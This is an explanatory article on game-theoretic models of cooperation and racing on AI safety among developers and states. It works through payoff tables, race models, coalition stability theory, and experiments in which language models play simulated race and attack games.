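# Partial and selective cooperation on AI safety among developers and states

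## What partial and selective cooperation mean

Cooperation on AI safety means that companies or states limit the risks from their own AI systems, expecting others to do the same. It can take the form of a treaty, a signed pledge, a common testing standard or an emergency line between two governments. The companies most involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The most important governments are those of the United States and China, the two states competing for leadership in the technology. These companies and governments bargain over safety investment, which is the money or time an actor spends, or the delay in development it accepts, to lower the risk from an AI system. Their agreements usually leave out some of the actors or some of the issues.

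### Why safety is partly a shared benefit

A developer that makes its system safer gets some of the benefit, because customers prefer products that work, and courts and regulators punish some companies whose products do harm. But part of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and a company that does not have to pay for it has too little reason to prevent it. With AI, the share of the harm that falls on outsiders could be very large. If a faulty system were running a power grid, the damage might exceed anything its developer or an insurer could cover.

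Protection against such a disaster is close to what economists call a public good, a benefit that the provider cannot keep from anyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Safety investment therefore benefits the developer, which can sell a reliable product, and also everyone else, including its competitors, by lowering the chance of a general disaster.

The company that invests in safety, however, bears the cost alone. Askell and colleagues include in that cost the work on data, testing, research into social effects, and the profit lost when a careful company decides not to build a system. Delay may be the largest cost, since a company that stops to test can lose the advantages of being first, such as customers who find it hard to switch or early access to scarce hardware and talent. Companies are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from the safety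 that others pay for without contributing.

### Who joins, and what the agreement covers

Partial cooperation means that only some of the relevant developers or states join an agreement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls for advanced models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either. The six signatories form a coalition, a group that has joined an agreement and acts in its joint interest. An outsider is an actor that has not joined but whose conduct matters to the agreement.

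Selective cooperation is an agreement that covers only some issues, or applies only to chosen partners, while rivalry continues elsewhere. A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American account, in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the Chinese one, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), agree on that much. Neither government treated the channel as an end to their rivalry. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in November, he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

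The White House accord is both partial and selective. Only six companies signed it, and they voluntarily committed only to internal controls, an internal check on those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these commitments limits how fast a signatory may train its next model. Whether an agreement is partial also depends on who counts as relevant. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing leaves nobody out if only those two states count, but it is partial if every state that an AI disaster could hurt counts.

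### Careful or fast: two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why developers might fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain from it. In a simple case, two developers, A and B, each choose to be either careful, which means making the full safety investment, or fast, which means skipping it. A developer's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for it, counting both profit and danger. Its best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither developer gains by changing its choice alone.

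Suppose each developer gets 1 if both are fast. Each developer that is careful adds 2 to both payoffs, because both are safer, but subtracts 3 from its own for the money spent and ground lost. The numbers are only illustrative. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 2 from being careful and 3 from being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 from being careful and 1 from being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to be fast and get 1, although both would get 2 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Free-riding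 means being fast while the other is careful, which gets the free-rider 3. A promise from B to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because even if A believes it, A still gets more from being fast.

A dilemma for companies does not necessarily hurt anyone else. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war has the same structure, and customers gain from it; antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to avoid price wars. A race that cuts safety is different because the public bears part of the loss.

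Now change the story. One careless system is enough for a disaster that hits both developers, so care by one of them alone protects nobody. Care costs 1. A developer that is fast while the other is careful gains 1 from its lead. If both are careful, the safety is worth 3 to each. Starting again from 1 when both are fast, the payoffs are these:

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
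| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, each developer does best by matching the other, whether that means being careful or moving fast. There are two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one where both are careful. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Neither developer wants to exploit a careful partner, so the danger is that one will move fast because it expects the other to.

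The tables differ only in that the 2 and the 3 have swapped places. If the lead in the second story were worth 3 instead of 1, the developer that ran ahead would get 4, more than the 3 from joint care, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. So which game AI developers are in depends a good deal on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this value is uncertain. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they often come out ahead. The three authors chose to analyse the more pessimistic cases, in which coming first carries at least a moderate advantage.

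Askell and colleagues call the general problem a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each party believes it is better off not cooperating. An older, stricter definition requires that each party do better by not cooperating whatever the others do, which is true only of the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues' definition depends instead on what each party expects the others to do, so it also covers a stag hunt between players who distrust each other. They consider the stag hunt easier to solve, because any change in payoffs or beliefs that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

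Both tables show a single choice, but real developers interact repeatedly. If A expects B to retaliate next year, cheating this year is worth less, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. The three authors therefore think that one-off tables make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. But they add that if AI progress were very rapid, the race would be more like a single round, with little time for anyone to reward or punish.

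### Five things that make cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were early in applying this reasoning to AI companies. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, even if it competes in everything else.

Their rule is that care is rational when its expected payoff is higher than that of speed. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt above, care is worth 3p to A, because A gets 3 if B is careful and nothing if B is fast. Speed is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so care is better when p exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 2p and speed is worth 1 + 2p, so speed is better by 1 however much A trusts B.

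Five factors follow from the rule. The first column below gives the paper's names for them. The numbers come from the stag hunt above, with one payoff changed at a time for both players.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in payoff | Trust (p) that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other likelier to be careful | None; p itself rises | More than 1/2 |
| Shared upside | Joint care is worth more | 3 becomes 4 | More than 1/3 |
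| Low exposure | Being careful alone hurts less | 0 becomes 0.5 | More than 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Being fast alone gains less | 2 becomes 1 | More than 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Joint speed is worse | 1 becomes 0.5 | More than 1/3 |

A shorter companion piece, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples of conditions that favor cooperation. A company can earn trust by publishing what it spends on safety. The shared benefit of taking care is larger if good habits, adopted early, prevent failures and misuse. Lead solder is an example of low exposure. Electronics makers had to stop using it to sell in the European Union, and a competitor that kept using it could do them little harm because it could not sell there. USB connectors are an example of low advantage, because a maker that departed from the standard would gain almost nothing from plugs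 that no longer fit. The example of shared downside is the American nuclear industry, which set up and paid for its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident, presumably because one plant's failure had damaged the reputation of them all.

Low advantage may also explain why drug companies have not raced each other to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from being first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make a drug company bear much of the cost of an unsafe product.

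The factors reinforce one another. If a company shows that it trusts a competitor more, the competitor has reason to trust it more in return, and the same is true when it visibly loses trust. A close race raises the gain from running ahead, which also makes each company more suspicious that the other will do so.

More trust is not always good for safety, either. If the prisoner's dilemma is changed so that both developers being fast is dangerous enough to be worth −1 instead of 1, the best reply to a fast competitor is to be careful, since 0 beats −1, but the best reply to a careful one is still to be fast. Each developer hopes the other will hold back, and the more confident A is that B will be careful, the more inclined A is to be fast. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this kind from their claims about trust. The exception is awkward because one would naturally expect a worse disaster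 to make everyone more careful.

Their argument is structural, and they did not test it on a particular case. They also name several complications it leaves out: companies can take more or less care, a company can neglect safety without deciding to, and it may be hard to tell whether a competitor has kept its word.

### Where the two-player picture falls short

The tables show two equal players who each make one choice under the same rule. Real developers and states differ from this in four ways.

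1. Their stakes are unequal. The same precaution may cost one company far more than another, or bring it less. Joint care can then be best in total and still leave one of them worse off, in which case that company will hold out unless the others make a side payment, which is money, technology or access in return for joining.
2. There are more than two of them. Six companies can sign an accord while others watch, and each of the six then has to reckon with what the outsiders do as well as with the other five.
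3. They deal with each other on several issues at once. The United States agreed to the incident channel while it went on restricting China's access to high-end chips, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted ("SI", for super intelligence, has been the US administration's official name for AI since September 2026).
4. Each player is itself a group. The tables treat a state or a company as a unitary actor, one decision-maker with one consistent ranking of outcomes. Yet in November 2026, while President Trump was promising to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, Representative Yassamin Ansari was calling on Congress to pause its advanced development, as VOA also reported.

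## How unequal costs and payoffs change the choice between care and speed

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt above, both developers are in the same position. Suppose one of them, the leader, is ahead and the other, the laggard, is behind. The leader likes joint care best, because it keeps its lead and nobody causes a disaster. The laggard also prefers joint care to a reckless race, but it would most like to go fast while the leader is careful, since that is its chance to catch up. In the table, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the leader's number comes first.

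| Leader and laggard | Laggard careful | Laggard fast |
|---|---|---|
| Leader careful | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Leader fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the leader is careful, the laggard gets 4 from speed and 3 from care. If the leader is fast, the laggard gets 2 from speed and 1 from care. So the laggard always goes fast. The leader can work this out, and against a fast laggard it gets 2 from speed and only 1 from care, so it goes fast too. Both end up with 2, although joint care would have given the leader 4 and the laggard 3.

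More trust would not help here, because the leader is right to expect the laggard to choose speed. The leader has stag hunt preferences but races anyway, because one player with a prisoner's dilemma ranking is enough to prevent joint care. Joint care requires changing the laggard's payoffs. If the payoffs are amounts of money, the leader could agree to owe the laggard 1.5 whenever the laggard is careful. The laggard would then get 4.5 from joint care, which is more than the 4 it would get from speed, and the leader would keep 2.5, which is more than 2.

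### Safety as a handicap

Work on such races usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between the teams if another team wins safely. Enmity runs from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

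In one example, two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win by going just below 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20% chance of a good outcome instead of none. To prevent that, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the laggard could win only by giving up safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6, because the laggard gets 0.3 from letting it win and no more than 0.3 from undercutting it. In this two-team case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

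Knowing too much about a rival's progress can therefore lead teams to skimp on safety. With enmity at 1, two teams that both know the lead is only 0.05 will cut safety to 0.05. Teams that couldn't see how close the race was would have less reason to cut so far. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this an information hazard. They also infer from the 2016 paper that more competitors would leave less room for a pause. One likely reason is that when more teams compete, the best team is usually less far ahead of the second best.

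Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the 2016 model does not account for the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), covers rivals whose capabilities differ and who have incomplete information about those capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite both this paper and the 2016 paper for the view that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are closely matched, and that a smaller advantage from winning makes restraint easier.

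### When a pause serves one state and not the other

Roussel and colleagues apply the same approach to two states and ask when each would accept a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. The main changes from the 2016 model are that a state can only race or pause, and that a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. A lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

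Their formulas can produce the leader and laggard of the first table. Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe costs twice what a safe win is worth, and the frontrunner's lead gives it a 73% chance when both states do the same thing. (In the paper's notation, the capability gap and the technological uncertainty are both 0.1.) The expected payoffs, frontrunner first, are then:

| Moratorium game | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
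|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

The ranking is the same as in the first table, and both states again end up in a race they would rather avoid. The frontrunner would join a mutual pause if a catastrophe were at least 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard would join only if it were at least 2.8 times as bad, because a pause preserves the frontrunner's lead and a sprint is the laggard's best chance of winning.

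With the danger held constant, the size of the gap determines which game the two states are playing. At parity, each will pause if the other does, which makes it a stag hunt that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". If the gap doubles to 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance in an even contest and prefers to pause even if the laggard races, which the laggard still does. They call this case "Subversion". In "Safe Harmony", both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In "Preemption", the case shown in the table above, the only stable outcome is a race.

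A moratorium can be in both states' interest if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading, and cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, opinion polls, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year. This evidence is weak, because the polls measure what the public fears, and a government can sign a declaration of concern and still value supremacy more. Roussel and colleagues also think the room for a moratorium is limited at present. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

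### Racing and pacing over time

In all of these models, each player chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. A firm's speed runs from 0, a pause, to 1, racing. Its capability is its speed added up over time, so with time measured in years, a firm that races gains one unit a year.

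Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. If the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, a risk per year of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard grows or stays the same as that firm gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing capability stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

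Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Profit rises by a proportional rate α for each unit of the firm's own capability and falls by a proportional rate β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

Start with the two firms tied exactly at the threshold. Under joint pacing, both advance at speed g, stay at the threshold and run no risk. Their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. If r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firms mark down future money, the value of pacing for each dollar of current yearly profit is

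1 / [r − g(α − β)].

Under joint racing, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms run a rising hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Call it h. A constant risk of losing everything works like extra discounting, so the value of racing is

1 / [r − (α − β) + h].

Pacing has a smaller denominator, and so is worth more, when h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the yearly growth that the firms give up by slowing down together.

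Suppose α − β is 0.10 and g is 0.5. Firms that pace then give up half of 10% growth, so pacing beats racing once the effective hazard exceeds 5% a year. At a 15% discount rate, pacing is worth 10 times current yearly profit, while racing is worth 11.1 times if the hazard is 4% and 9.1 times if it is 6%.

The 4% case is the worrying one because both firms prefer to race and so have no reason to agree on anything, yet a constant 4% hazard adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms in this model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the loss to society.

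#### What the leader and the follower do

When one firm is ahead under pacing, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. If the leader starts exactly on the threshold, it may advance at speed g while the follower closes the gap. Once they are level, the two pace together. A fast follower is therefore a step toward joint care here, although it ruined joint care in the first table. The follower also has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

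If safety is far behind, the pacing strategy never leads to pacing, because the leader prefers to race and keep its lead. Waiting would mean a long period of lost growth, and the existing danger would continue in the meantime.

#### Why racing can survive above 5%

Suppose α is 0.16 and β is 0.06. A firm that slows alone from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α, or 8 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows as well, the rival's progress hurts the firm less, and it regains 3 points, for a net loss of 5.

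At an effective hazard of 6%, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless would give up 8 points by pacing to avoid a 6-point risk, and it would avoid that risk only until the rival passed the threshold. Racing is therefore still an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard, with these numbers | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing; permanent joint pacing cannot be |
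| 5% to 8% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 8% | Pacing; racing at all times cannot be |

Above 8%, a leader facing a rival that always races gains by unilaterally slowing down for a while. Fudenberg and Koh's own example, which uses larger parameters, falls in the middle region. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

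Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one boundary falls from 5% to 2% and the other from 8% to 3.2%. The firms can't speed up safety progress in the model, because the threshold rises at a fixed rate and their only safety investment is delay. They also have the same α and β and can differ only in how far along they are, so the model doesn't cover a firm that loses more by taking care than its rival does.

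#### Capabilities that the rival cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest system for a fixed lag before deploying it. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret during that lag. With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, it builds a lead of a quarter of a unit, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

In the middle region, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest workable lag is about 3.9 years at a constant hazard of 6%, about ten months at 5.25%, and zero at 5%. The less the firms stand to gain from pacing, the sooner each has to be able to see what the other is doing. Below 5%, pacing is impossible however open the firms are, and above 8% it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

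Openness helps here but does harm in the 2016 model. In that model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use news of a close rival only to cut safety further. Here, firms can change speed later in response to a breach, and the prospect of that response keeps both of them slow. More openness between real developers could have either effect, depending on whether they can still respond to what they learn.

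### Races among many developers

Other models, from evolutionary game theory, assume that players copy those who do better rather than calculate their best reply. Researchers use them to study which behavior spreads. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to an AI race in which unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but may lose everything in a setback.

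Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only if no setback occurs, so they would do better if all were careful once the risk of a setback exceeds one third. But care spreads by imitation only if it does better than unsafe work against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one, so care spreads only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work takes over even though developers would do better if all were careful.

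In a long race with a distant prize, caution can spread even when developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues judge outcomes by the developers' average payoff, so a rule that looks excessive in their model could still be worthwhile for a public that bears part of the damage.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modeled this game on networks, where each developer competes only with those it is linked to. Almost nothing changed on a square grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbors, but unsafe behavior fell in nearly all the settings they tried on networks where a few developers have many links and most have few. They conclude that a regulator might influence a whole industry by focusing on a well-connected minority.

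Inequality helps in this model and hurts in the leader–laggard game, but the two involve different kinds of inequality. Cimpeanu and colleagues vary how many rivals a developer has, but keep the cost of care and the speed gained by skipping it the same for every developer. Their simulations also use populations of 100 to about 1,000 players, and there is much less scope for imitation among the handful of companies at the frontier.

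### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the research organization RAND, model two identical countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. Each can develop at a baseline pace or accelerate by doing less to manage risk. If either accelerates, both bear the same cost, c, when AGI arrives.

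Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and a country at the baseline pace has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance and expects 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 75% and expects 80 − c, where c is the cost of accelerating. If c is 10, accelerating alone yields 70, and since a country also does better to accelerate when its rival does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so mutual restraint is stable. The paper calls this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt. The game changes from one type to the other when c equals 20, the expected gain from accelerating alone before subtracting c.

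In their RAND paper, Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge the benefits of being first to outweigh the risks. They do not claim that the race must be one, despite the paper's title. They also consider a version with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. In that version, restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady progress under restraint has a higher payoff than progress in a race.

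*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, puts the dividing line elsewhere. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds may lose control, which would be a disaster for both. If winning is worth 1 and disaster −9, then at a 5% chance of disaster, building while the other side pauses is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, which is better than the 0 from pausing. At a 20% chance, it is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so each side would rather pause as long as the other does. The dividing line with these values is a 10% chance of disaster. If disaster were worth −1 instead, the line would be at 50%.

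That line does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. In both games, the fear of losing explains why a side builds when it expects its rival to build, but it gives no reason to break a pause that the other side is keeping. The essay is right about this, and the point weakens the common argument that a pause is hopeless because defeat would be unbearable. Each side would still need to make sure that its rival has really paused.

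In both models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from running ahead of a restrained rival exceeds the expected loss from the disaster this might cause. The RAND paper and the essay differ on which is larger today. The RAND paper says this depends on what the two governments believe, and predicts that incentives will favor acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms based on a shared understanding of the risks. The essay argues that the people in charge already believe the risk is high enough for the expected loss to exceed the gain, noting that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run Anthropic and xAI, have put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

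That evidence does not establish the conclusion. A 10% chance of disaster is enough to offset the expected gain from winning only for someone who thinks disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and neither man's estimate shows how he weighs the two. A reader of the essay replied that for an aging decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever, which would greatly raise the value of winning.

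The essay also gives both sides the same chance of losing control. Suppose one state puts its own risk at 5% because it trusts its engineers, and the other puts its own at 20%. With the values above, the confident state gains by building while the other pauses, but the worried state doesn't. The confident state is then in a prisoner's dilemma and the worried one in a stag hunt. This is the same unequal game as in the first table, except that the difference comes from confidence instead of a lag.

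In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the choice also depends on how soon firms can see each other's progress. When firms tied at the threshold see it immediately, permanent pacing fails only if both prefer racing, so they face no prisoner's dilemma. If the lag is long enough, the dilemma returns. Both firms would gain from pacing, but neither can rely on the other to pace, because the other can profit from racing in secret.

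### Race games with people and language models

Experiments can test whether players in such games behave as the models predict. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play a two-company race, and compared the results with data on 340 people from an earlier study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. In each round, a company chose safe work, for 1 unit of progress, or unsafe work, for 1.5 units and a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but risked losing everything. That risk grew with its share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

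Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, which covered 87% of the sequences. People produced all eleven patterns, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three. A model can therefore match the human average and still represent a group of people poorly.

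In the human data, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe work more often. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front or tied for the lead. When the researchers described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose unsafe work 50% of the time when last and 63% when in front or tied. The experiment did not assign positions at random, so it cannot show that being behind caused the difference. Its rules also encourage players who are behind to be reckless, because only a winner can suffer the setback, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model harms both firms.

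It is also doubtful that every model understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing which letter stood for the safe choice also changed how it played.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used language models to study the effect of a third rival. The game is not about AI development. In each round an agent attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The outcomes for an agent, from best to worst, are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. Four models each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320.

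| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |

Part of the rise with three agents is automatic, because one more player can attack. But individual agents also attacked more often. Chupilkin's counts imply that 49% of agents (79 of 160) attacked in the two-agent games and 62% (149 of 240) in the three-agent games. The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, while 96% of GPT-5's games across the four conditions ended in an attack.

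There is little reason to think the results carry over to states, and Chupilkin does not claim that they do. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before either agent had learned anything about the other. Governments negotiating over AI have dealt with each other for decades and have other business to settle at the same time. They can also respond to a breach with measures milder than an attack, which Chupilkin's agents could not do.

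## How large a group will hold together, and what it takes to enlarge it

When there are more than two actors, each can let the others form a coalition and benefit from the safety they provide without joining. The two-player games leave out this option. Economists developed the theory of this choice for environmental treaties, because a country benefits from a cleaner sea or a steadier climate whether or not it has signed. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so members have to find it worth keeping.

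*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) sets two conditions for a coalition. Its members have to do better than they would with no agreement, and it has to be stable. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Both tests assume that only one actor leaves or joins, though the other members may adjust how much they do in response.

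### Six actors and a coalition of three

Take n identical actors. Each chooses a safety effort q, and Q is the total effort of all of them. Everyone benefits from the total but pays for its own part, so each gets

Q − q²/2.

For an outsider, one more unit of effort brings a benefit of 1 and costs q, so it stops at q = 1. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k of them, so each member goes on until q = k. The members then supply k² between them and the outsiders n − k. Putting that total into the formula gives

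- each member: k²/2 − k + n
- each outsider: k² − k + n − 1/2

A member that leaves a coalition of k becomes an outsider to a coalition of k − 1. Its gain from leaving, which is its payoff as an outsider minus its payoff as a member, is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. This gain is negative for a coalition of two, zero for three and positive for anything larger, so at most three actors hold together, however many there are in all.

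With six actors, the payoffs are these:

| Coalition size | Each member | Each outsider | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 42 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 57 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 93 |
| 6 | 18 | – | 108 |

All six would be far better off in a full coalition, at 18 each, than with no agreement. But if one left and the other five carried on, the one that left would get 25.5. A coalition of three holds only if indifferent members stay, since each gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, assume that an indifferent actor joins. Under the opposite assumption, the largest coalition that holds has two members.

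Karp and Simon split the gain from joining into two parts, which shows why the fourth actor stays out. To join a coalition of three, it first has to raise its own effort from 1 to 3, which lowers its payoff by 2. All four members then raise their effort from 3 to 4, which adds 0.5 to its payoff, so it loses 1.5 overall. In this example, the second part is 0.5 at every coalition size, but the loss from the first part grows with size because a newcomer has to raise its effort by more to match the existing members.

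The coalition of three achieves 32% of the gain that full cooperation would bring when there are six actors, but 3% when there are twenty. Barrett likewise found, in two different models, that a self-enforcing treaty can do little to improve on having no treaty when many countries share a resource.

The limit of three members depends on how costs rise with effort. Karp and Simon prove that, when benefits rise in proportion to total effort, the limit holds as long as the cost of one more unit of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate. If the cost does not rise this way, a stable coalition can be any size. Karp and Simon argue that the condition often fails in practice, for instance when countries can choose among several technologies for cutting pollution.

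They also retell an example of Barrett's in which a large coalition is stable but achieves little. Suppose each of six actors can supply one unit of safety at a cost of 5.5, and each unit is worth 1 to every actor. Only a coalition of all six would supply it, since the members' combined benefit from each unit is then 6, which exceeds the cost. If one left, the other five would stop, so all six stay because each gets 0.5 by staying and nothing by leaving. Now suppose the cost falls to 2.5. Three members are enough to make the effort worthwhile, so a fourth can leave and the other three will continue. The coalition of six produced a total net benefit of 3, while the coalition of three produces 10.5, out of a possible 21 if all six took part. The lower cost makes the stable coalition smaller, even though the six actors together do better.

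### What the others do after one leaves

These results assume that the remaining members keep cooperating after one leaves. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts this "small stable coalitions" view with a more optimistic one, in which everybody can cooperate. A common version of the optimistic view assumes that the coalition breaks up as soon as anyone leaves, as Finus explains in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (2008). In the six-actor example, a leaver would then get 5.5 instead of 25.5, so nobody would leave. But the other five would have to carry out the threat, and each would drop from 13.5 to 5.5 by doing so. Finus thinks the assumption does little to explain why global environmental cooperation has been so hard in practice.

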